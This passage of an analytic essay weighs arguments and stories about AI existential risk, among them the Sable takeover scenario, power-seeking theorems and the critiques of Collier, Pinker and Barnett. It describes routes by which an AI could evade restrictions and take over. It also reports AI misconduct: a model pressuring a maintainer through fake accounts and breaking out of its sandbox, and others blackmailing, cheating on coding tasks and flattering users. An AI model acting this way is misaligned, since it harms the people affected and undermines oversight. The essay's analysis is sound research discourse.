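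Tarsney avoids the mistake. He uses randomly generated goals to represent our ignorance, and says plainly that he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random. Thorstad, building on Gallow's work, concludes that the case for power-seeking needs more assumptions than many people have thought, including claims about how developers build a system, what it is able to learn and what environment it trains in. Adding these claims would make the argument longer and easier to attack, but the argument would then be about AI that people might build.

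In a footnote, Nordmann distinguishes what is physically possible, meaning consistent with the laws of nature, from what is technically possible, meaning what people can build. Premise 2 claims only logical possibility, which is weaker than either. A mind that wants only paperclips could be logically possible but physically impossible, or physically possible but beyond anyone's ability to build. People might also be able to build one and never do so. Optimists can skip steps too, for instance by starting with "if learning from human writing gives models human values" and concluding that today's training methods are safe.

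### Lazar's charge of determinism

The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a different objection in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He uses "technological determinism" to mean the view that we can reliably predict a technology's overall effects from its internal properties alone. He thinks that much of the theory of existential risk from AI is "explicitly deterministic in this sense". Some of its supporters believe they can know that superintelligent AI would end human life unless someone makes a profound discovery first, even if they know nothing about the world it arrives in.

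Lazar compares this with earlier predictions that turned out too simple. Because recommendation algorithms could trap people in echo chambers, writers assumed that they would. When language models became good at writing, some people expected fake content alone to destroy democratic institutions. Both predictions left out how people and institutions would respond.

He does recommend thinking ahead, by asking what hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's AI systems entered today's institutions. For example, a few large platform companies already have great power over their users, so AI agents deployed on those platforms would tend to concentrate power further. This is a tendency people can resist, not a prediction of how everything will turn out.

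Lazar limits this method to futures within what he calls the technological horizon, meaning those we can understand reasonably well from what we know about AI and society today. He suspects that AI capable of transforming every part of society lies within this horizon. Such AI will probably resemble current systems, and the companies now at the frontier will probably build it. He therefore criticizes theorists of existential risk for looking only at the AI itself, not for looking too far ahead.

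Lazar also gives an example of what a deterministic theory would miss. Researchers warned early that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities. He thinks the harm so far has been less severe than a reader of those warnings might have expected, largely because researchers exposed the biases and proposed remedies in time.

The best reply is that social details matter less as the gap in power grows, just as a beginner's habits matter little in a chess game against a grandmaster. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes determinism at length but grants that it draws attention to hard constraints, such as limits on energy, that will almost certainly apply to future systems. Tarsney's result about nearly absolute power gives the reply some formal support, though he allows that an agent might not seek such power if it already expected to do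 very well without it or if gaining it required very large sacrifices.

Tarsney adds that convergence may be little help in predicting what agents will do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for absolute power and seeking it is risky. So the reply works only if one AI system, or a group acting together, could get far ahead of everyone else. That depends on facts about society, such as how many companies build such systems, how quickly rivals catch up and what governments allow.

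Even the link between one agent's power and another's loss holds only when the agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so meek that each would give way to anyone who asked for something else. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the toppings.

Defenders can also reply that their argument already includes society. Carlsmith's version has one premise about people's incentives to build AI agents and another about which systems look attractive to deploy. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) calls the narrative of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, "explicitly fatalistic", but in the same sentence describes it as a warning of catastrophe unless people intervene drastically. Anyone who calls for a halt to AI development must think people can halt it. *The Stories We Govern By* finds determinism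 among MIRI's opponents too, including in Andreessen's faith in markets and the claim by DAIR, an AI research institute, that AI will inevitably entrench inequality without a radical change of direction. These look more like conditional forecasts than strict determinism.

That answers the charge of fatalism better than the charge of leaving things out. Jedlička extends the second charge even to scenarios in which people gradually lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy, culture and government. Those scenarios describe society, but he says they include only feedback that makes the danger worse.

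The omission can make a large difference. A harm that grows by 10% every year will be nearly seven times as large after 20 years. If public reaction cuts the growth rate by one percentage point each year, so that the harm grows by 10%, then 9%, then 8% and eventually shrinks, it will be only about 7% larger after 20 years than at the start. The assumption that people would react that strongly is itself a forecast, and their reaction might create new dangers. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before the technology arrives.

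### Models simple enough to solve

A mathematical model might seem a better way than any forecast to test an argument about what strong optimization does. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, asked what such a model would have to contain. They start from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their "Extinction-level" version is the hypothesis that almost any goal people could write down for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

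They explain their approach with the example of a rocket. Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob objects that it is aimed at where the Moon is now, and that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. Alice and Bob can test this objection with an imperfect model of spaceflight, but the Moon has to move in that model, however rigorous the calculations are.

Kovarik and colleagues then break a common argument for their hypothesis into four steps and work out what a model needs in order to test each one.

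| Step in the argument | What the model needs | A model that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Ideas like "human" and "harm" that aren't basic building blocks | One where the AI's two actions are "help" and "harm" |
| A wrong goal gives an AI reason to take things apart for resources | Nearly everything can be changed or dismantled | A virtual conference venue full of objects that do nothing |
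| Enough disruption kills everyone | Some outcome that represents human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| A powerful AI gets around restrictions | At least one way around them, such as acting through other people or copying itself | A model of Earth inside the game *Minecraft* |

Someone must also have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. And the model can be used to prove something only if a team of outstanding experts could find a near-optimal strategy for each goal and show rigorously that it is near-optimal. This is possible for some simple forms of poker, but the real world is too complex.

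These requirements conflict because everything in the middle column makes a model harder to solve. The example with four outcomes and a shutdown request is easy to solve because it contains so little detail. It doesn't describe any people within outcome A, for instance. The power-seeking theorems have a similar limitation when they represent shutdown as a single predefined state. But Kovarik and colleagues don't prove that every adequate model would be too complex to solve, and experts can solve more complex models as their tools improve.

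The obvious alternative is to experiment, but that may require building more and more powerful AI, which would increase the risk researchers wanted to measure. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction from AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

### Does that excuse the argument from testing?

A claim can be hard to test as a whole and still have good evidence behind it. Nobody can fight a nuclear war to find out whether smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests around the world, but scientists can study how smoke rises, how long it stays in the air and how crops respond to less sunlight. Andreessen, however, treats the lack of a test as close to a refutation. *Why They Disagree* reconstructs his view as holding that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, and that arguments about existential risk from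 AI are such claims. His objection that the argument can't be tested is also hard to reconcile with his objection that it contradicts itself, since a real contradiction would refute it.

If no solvable model could capture the danger, we should expect to have neither a proof nor a disproof of it, whether or not it is real, so the absence of either is not evidence for or against it. Someone who thought the risk was 10% before reading Kovarik and colleagues should still think so afterwards. Someone who thought it was 95% still has to justify that confidence, and can't use the theorems to do so, because the models behind them leave out much of what the argument depends on.

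Even if the whole argument is hard to test, its parts should still be tested. Kovarik and colleagues hope that researchers can split the question into smaller problems and study each with a manageable model. They illustrate the fourth step, getting around restrictions, with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot might persuade someone to act for it, build a second robot, damage its own cameras so that it can't see the line, or rub out the chalk. Researchers have since observed milder behavior of this kind without putting humanity at risk, such as when Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

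Even after researchers test the parts of an argument, estimates for the whole can vary widely. If researchers established three of the four steps with 95% confidence each, and people's estimates for the last one ranged from 10% to 90%, their estimates for the whole argument would range from about 9% to 77%. This calculation assumes that each figure takes the other steps as given, which is hard to arrange when researchers study each step in a separate model.

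Even a complete proof of the hypothesis would not remove the need for a forecast. The proof would apply only to goals that an AI pursued to the extreme. Kovarik and colleagues treat how much optimization is enough to cause a disaster as a separate, harder question. Someone would have to answer it and then estimate whether people will ever build a system that optimizes that strongly.

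## When critics attack the story, do they miss the argument?

Someone who objects to a story about AI may be making any of four objections. They may object to a detail that the author could change without affecting the argument, such as the size of the paperclips. They may reject a premise of the argument and use the story to show what is wrong with it. They may accept that the events are possible but deny that anyone has shown them to be likely. Or they may object to the method of arguing from stories. Defenders often reply to all four objections by saying that the story was only an illustration, but this answers only the objection to details.

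The deletion test also works on objections. If an objection no longer applies to any premise once we take out the story's characters and props, the critic was attacking a detail. If it still applies, the defender needs to answer it.

### Tiny smiling faces

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) recounts a dispute that began in 2006 between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, who had written about superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky imagined developers training a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. They then give an AI the goal of producing whatever the network classifies as a smile. This seems to work while the AI is weak. Once the AI can build things out of molecules, it fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because the network was never trained on such faces and classifies them as smiles.

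Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. But the story only requires the scoring network, not the AI, to confuse the two, because the AI acts on the network's scores.

In 2011, Yudkowsky dropped the tiny faces. He wrote that even if the developers somehow excluded them, the AI would fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the faces, so an objection to the size alone misses it. Part of Hibbard's objection still applies, though. A very intelligent AI could see that smiles are a crude measure of happiness, and it isn't obvious why the AI would keep using them.

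### Would a superintelligence misread its instructions?

The psychologist Steven Pinker made that objection to a whole class of stories in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018). In one, an AI with the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, an AI meant to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips. Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting" because they require an AI that is brilliant enough to rewire brains but still makes elementary mistakes about what people mean. He thinks that interpreting a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence, and that only in a television comedy does a robot respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it.

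The usual reply is that an AI can understand a wish without caring about it. Suppose an AI can either put everyone on a drip or help them build a pleasant society. It correctly predicts that its programmers would rate the drip 0 out of 10 and the society 10 out of 10. But its utility function counts hours of pleasure per person per day, and it expects 24 from the drip and 8 from the society, so it chooses the drip. If its utility function were the programmers' rating, it would choose the society, though its understanding of what they wanted would be the same.

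Pinker should find this reply hard to reject, because he relies on the same distinction a few paragraphs earlier. He argues there that robots won't want to conquer us, since being smart is not the same as wanting something. If goals are separate from intelligence, a smart robot need not have the goal of doing what people mean.

Pinker also complains that the stories need people foolish enough to give an AI control of the universe without testing it. This complaint passes the deletion test, because the argument does assume that developers will fail to catch the problem in time. Pinker treats that assumption as absurd. This is harder to do now than it was in 2018, because Anthropic has admitted that its tests gave no warning of Mythos 5's recklessness.

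Loosemore argues that any capable AI would know that its reasoning can fail, because its concepts are vague and it has to cut its searches short. He says that the story makes sense only if the AI answers "I don't care" when the programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is the result of a design error. Such an AI, he argues, would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't. He predicts that it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

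But defenders expect the AI to say "I don't care." When the programmers tell it that they meant to give it another goal, they are telling it a fact about themselves. An AI could accept that fact, and doubt every one of its beliefs, without gaining a reason to change what it wants.

Loosemore's argument is stronger on a narrower point. He suggests adding code that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called a check like this a very good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they were always satisfied. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check with its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. If the check removes every unapproved plan from the AI's options, it removes the rewiring plan too. Yudkowsky's worry applies when approval is an outcome for the AI to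 maximize. Byrnes claims that training tends to turn rules into goals about outcomes, which is a reason to take that worry seriously.

Loosemore also thought the stories assumed a machine whose goals were written as explicit statements in a logical system. He pointed out that nobody had built such a machine with anything close to human abilities, whereas seven billion people think by balancing many weak constraints at once. This objection doesn't depend on the drips or smiles in the stories, so he hadn't missed the argument. He was also largely right about what people would build, since nobody writes a language model's goals into it as a list of statements. But the argument from goal misgeneralization doesn't need such a list, and he didn't address that argument. Mythos 5 is a small example of the problem, since it understood more than it acted on.

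### The burning building

People later disputed whether a well-known story was about AI at all. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines that you are in a wheelchair outside a burning building with your mother trapped inside. You have an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time, more often after some outcomes than others. If it resets 99% of the time after a coin lands heads and 1% of the time after tails, the odds of tails rise from even to 99:1.

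The Pump doesn't understand English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and set it to favor futures in which she is farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Suppose that without the Pump there was a 10% chance of a firefighter carrying her 20 meters away, and a 0.01% chance of an explosion throwing her 200 meters. If the Pump keeps the rescue one time in a million and the explosion one time in ten, the explosion becomes 100 times as likely as the rescue. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes everything you value.

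Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models should have made Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI more optimistic. A helper can fail you because your instructions don't capture what you want, or because it doesn't want to follow them. Barnett says MIRI expected both problems to be hard, citing a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Yet OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what people meant, and could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person.

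Barnett claims that people once expected to have to write human values down, and can now get a usable version of them by asking a model. He insists that he isn't accusing MIRI of thinking that an AI would never understand those values.

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble predicting what humans value. The essay was about how much information someone would have to put into an AI's goals. Its central example wasn't an AI, and he said he would have used one if he had been writing about what AIs can't do.

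The essay's claim, without the mother and the Pump, is that any short physical description of what we want leaves out something important, and that a powerful enough process will find the gap. The explosion and the fall are counterexamples to the view that a short description is enough. GPT-4 doesn't refute them, and Barnett accepts this narrow point. He rejects a premise of the larger argument, that people would have to supply the long description themselves. Replying that he misread the story doesn't answer him, because he was using the story to attack that premise.

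Although the story contains no AI, readers could reasonably take it as part of the case for AI risk. The essay compares genies of different power and intelligence, and Yudkowsky explains in a note how its point applies to superintelligence.

The better replies to Barnett address his premise. One reader summarized him as claiming that the description can now be very short, because it only has to tell an AI to ask GPT what is good. Another objected that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is just as short, and nobody thinks that solves the problem. The phone comparison is a little unfair, since developers can build a model into an AI to judge every plan, which no one on the phone could do. But such a judge has to be extremely reliable. If it wrongly approves one disastrous plan in a million, and the AI considers a billion disastrous plans, the judge will approve 1,000 of them, and a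 system searching for high scores will tend to find them.

### Three chapters about Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, relies on stories far more heavily. Chapters seven to nine tell a fictional story in which Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic, takes over the world. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls these chapters a "sci-fi parable" in which the AI explores many ways of gaining power and then releases a highly contagious disease that seems mild.

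In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain what the fiction is for. They write that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that any one path is very unlikely, but they think the outcome is often easier to predict than the path, as in Yudkowsky's chess comparison. They also say stories can be compelling in ways that dry reason can't.

So far, this section has treated Sable as an illustration. But the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also gives reasons for particular choices in the story, and some of these are claims about the future. Galvanic is fairly careful so that Sable faces a challenge, which is a storytelling reason. The story has only one AI as smart as Sable "in part because it’s realistic", which is a forecast and needs evidence.

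AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists what changed when the video series later retold the story in a 40-minute video. These changes come close to testing which details the argument needs. Some only simplified the story. In the book, for example, Sable works on a large set of math problems and the pandemic comes in several waves, and it's hard to see how either detail could affect the argument. Other changes made Sable more like current AI systems. The book's Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, which could matter a good deal because developers who can read an AI's reasoning have a better chance of noticing a plot.

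### Does the argument need a fast takeoff?

The most useful criticism of the book is about a premise the story introduces. In her September 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, Collier says the Sable chapters depend heavily on fast takeoff, a rapid and sharp rise from subhuman to superhuman ability at most intellectual tasks. She thinks the book's claim that humanity gets only one real chance to align a superintelligence also depends on it. Yet she found only two sentences about fast takeoff, in the introduction, and no defense of it. Yudkowsky told her, in response to an earlier version of the review, that he doesn't believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff. Collier disagrees because she thinks that without some radical break, it is very hard to accept either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

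Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) found the same gap in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after, and say that a solution tested in the first period has to work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues ask why the line should be so sharp. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They think AI systems will probably spend time in the same middle ground, where people can notice problems and correct them.

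Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this sort of objection with another story. If you enslaved young dragons, it wouldn't much matter how fast they grew, because once they were all mature they would look at each other, nod and roast you.

This example illustrates what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an AI design has 64 flaws that could turn it against people. Sixty show up while the AI is still weak enough to correct, and four appear only when it is too powerful to stop. With each new generation, developers find and fix half of the remaining visible flaws. If progress is fast and they get only two generations, 15 visible flaws remain along with the four hidden ones. If progress is slow and they get six, about one visible flaw remains along with the same four hidden ones.

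Yudkowsky is right that the argument can do without fast takeoff, but it then needs the premise that at least one fatal flaw will stay hidden however long people study weaker systems. The dragon story assumes this premise rather than supporting it, since in the story we can learn nothing about adult dragons from how the young ones behave. The Microsoft comparison has the opposite bias, since we already know that Microsoft's managers don't want to kill everyone.

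Collier's objection therefore survives the deletion test in a slightly different form. The book needs an argument for fast takeoff or for hidden flaws, and a reader who finishes it believing in either probably got that belief from the fiction. AI research has sped up a great deal since she wrote, but companies still release many models along the way. The drop in sandbox-breaking between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 suggests that they can correct some flaws once they see them, though it doesn't show how many flaws they can't see.

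Some details of a story matter only to some conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier argues that this proposal follows from specific beliefs, such as that the danger will come from a single superintelligent AI that no other system can watch or counter. Someone could replace Sable with five rival AIs and still make a good case that AI is dangerous, but the case for the chip limit might be weaker.

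Collier applies much the same test to the book's point that developers grow modern AIs through training instead of crafting them by hand, which the book treats as a reason to expect strange values. In 2006, Yudkowsky expected developers to craft AIs by hand, and he reached the same conclusion. Collier reasons that if the conclusion holds either way, the fact about training can't be what supports it. This is a little too quick, because hand-written values and trained values could each go wrong for separate reasons. Still, it would be a surprising coincidence if such a large change in how people build AI had no effect on how confident anyone should be in the conclusion.

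### Cookies from a coworker

Barnett and colleagues also attack the step from possible to likely. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its motives, because many goals could make an AI enjoy acting friendly, and most of them would end badly if a powerful AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues answer that you could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or trying to poison everybody, and most possible motives for sharing cookies may not be generous. But the poisoning theory is still implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

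The cookie example makes the usual objection to counting possible goals, which is a good objection and applies directly to a bridging premise. But the example is less reassuring if the boss has spent months training the coworker to bring cookies and fires anyone who doesn't. The cookies are probably still safe to eat, but they are no longer much evidence that the coworker is generous. Language models are more like this trained coworker. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the models' friendliness is weak evidence of good motives, but that doesn't make it evidence of murderous ones, as Barnett and colleagues rightly argue.

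They also dispute the word "alien". Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI systems blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks, praised Hitler or flattered users into delusions, and say that a theory of alien drives predicts this behavior. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things. One commenter on a repost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the question didn't matter, because a superintelligent human with selfish goals could be a disaster too. The commenter is right if the conclusion is only that AI is dangerous, but the book's conclusion that everyone dies depends on AI drives being alien. Some people with enormous power would let others live, and if AI drives are broadly human, some AIs might as well.

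### Is it theology?

Barnett and colleagues attack the book's method in the same essay. They say that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction. In the chapter meant to explain why AIs will have the wrong goals, they found about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, and practically no research on real systems. They conclude that the book is closer to theology than to science, because its claims are about beings that don't exist and rest on long chains of reasoning that no observation could refute.

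The complaint about parables is separate from the complaint about evidence. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares cut every parable, Barnett and colleagues would still ask what the theory predicts about systems people can test. A commenter replied that logical arguments are legitimate too, and that dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable. That may be true, but it's a reason to have little confidence either way.

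Barnett and colleagues seem to contradict themselves when they call the theory unfalsifiable and also say that well-behaved chatbots count against it. They can resolve this by arguing that the theory either predicts that current AIs will plot against people, and so looks wrong, or predicts nothing about current AIs, and so gains no support when they misbehave.

Probability theory supports the second half of that. Suppose someone is 50% confident in the theory of alien drives, expects an 80% chance of seeing alarming behavior in current models, and would be 60% confident after seeing it. Their average confidence across the two outcomes, weighted by the chance of each, has to equal the 50% they started with. So 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × x = 0.5, where x is their confidence if they don't see alarming behavior, which should therefore fall to 10%. Collier made the same complaint about the book, writing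 that its thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence".

None of this shows that the theory is false. Someone who rejects the book's method still has to say which of the five premises they doubt. Barnett and colleagues doubt premise 3. They think training gives developers much finer control over an AI's motives than evolution had over ours, because training adjusts the network itself, while evolution could only adjust genes. This objection would be just as strong if the book contained no stories.

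### Calling it an illustration afterwards

Defenders can make the opposite mistake. An author tells a story, and the audience comes away more worried. When a critic challenges a step in it, the author says the story was only an illustration. This is fair if the author has argued for the step elsewhere. If not, the audience has accepted a claim that nobody has to defend, and vivid detail makes people more likely to accept it.

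Yudkowsky and Soares are only partly guilty of this. They said openly that Sable wasn't a prediction, and they argue at length for some of what the story assumes, such as the claim that an AI with strange goals would have no use for people. But they can't call the speed of Sable's rise an illustration when the book gives no other reason to believe in it. Yudkowsky's 2024 note is a milder case. It describes the essay's narrow claim accurately, but over the previous 17 years the essay had persuaded people of broader ones. Barnett remarked in a later exchange that parables are rarely wrong in any strict sense, which makes them easy to retreat to.

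Critics do the same thing with stories of their own. Pinker compares the fear of AI to worrying that jet planes, having outflown eagles, will someday swoop down and seize our cattle. The comparison works because jets don't have goals. If they chose their own routes and their owners rewarded them for bringing back cattle, the worry would be sensible. Whether AI systems will have goals is in dispute, so the comparison both illustrates Pinker's argument and contains one of its premises.

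### What each side owes

A simple convention would prevent many of these disputes. Authors would say in advance which details of a story they could change without weakening their case, and what would have to be true for them to change the others. For Sable, the list might look like this:

| Detail | Could the authors change it? |
|---|---|
| Sable works on a large set of math problems | Yes, any long and difficult task would do |
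| The pandemic comes in several waves | Yes |
| Sable reasons in numbers that people can't read | Only if developers would also miss the danger in reasoning they could read |
| No other AI is as smart as Sable | Only if rival AIs would fail to stop it, or would join it |
| Sable's abilities grow very quickly | Only if studying weaker AIs for longer still wouldn't reveal the fatal flaw |

The last three rows are premises, and each needs an argument outside the story. The authors could write the list in a page, and while writing it they might find that they had no argument for one of the rows.

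Critics would do better to name the premise they reject without mentioning the story. Instead of "No superintelligence would be stupid enough to put us on a drip," a critic could say "Training that makes an AI understand instructions will also make it follow them as intended." Anyone could then look for evidence for or against that claim, and a defender couldn't dismiss it as a quibble about drips. In the dispute over Amodei's remark about single-minded AI, it would have helped to say whether he was rejecting the single goal or the assumption that the AI cares only about results.

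It's less clear what critics should do when the authors never stated a premise. A commenter on the Mechanize essay wished that its authors had tried to strengthen the book's argument before refuting it. That would have been more useful to readers, but critics can't be obliged to do it in every case. Barnett and colleagues complain that there is no standard version of the case for AI risk, and if a critic builds a better version, others can reply that nobody holds it. It seems fairer to expect the people who make the case to state their premises first. Once they have, critics have no excuse for continuing to attack the story instead.
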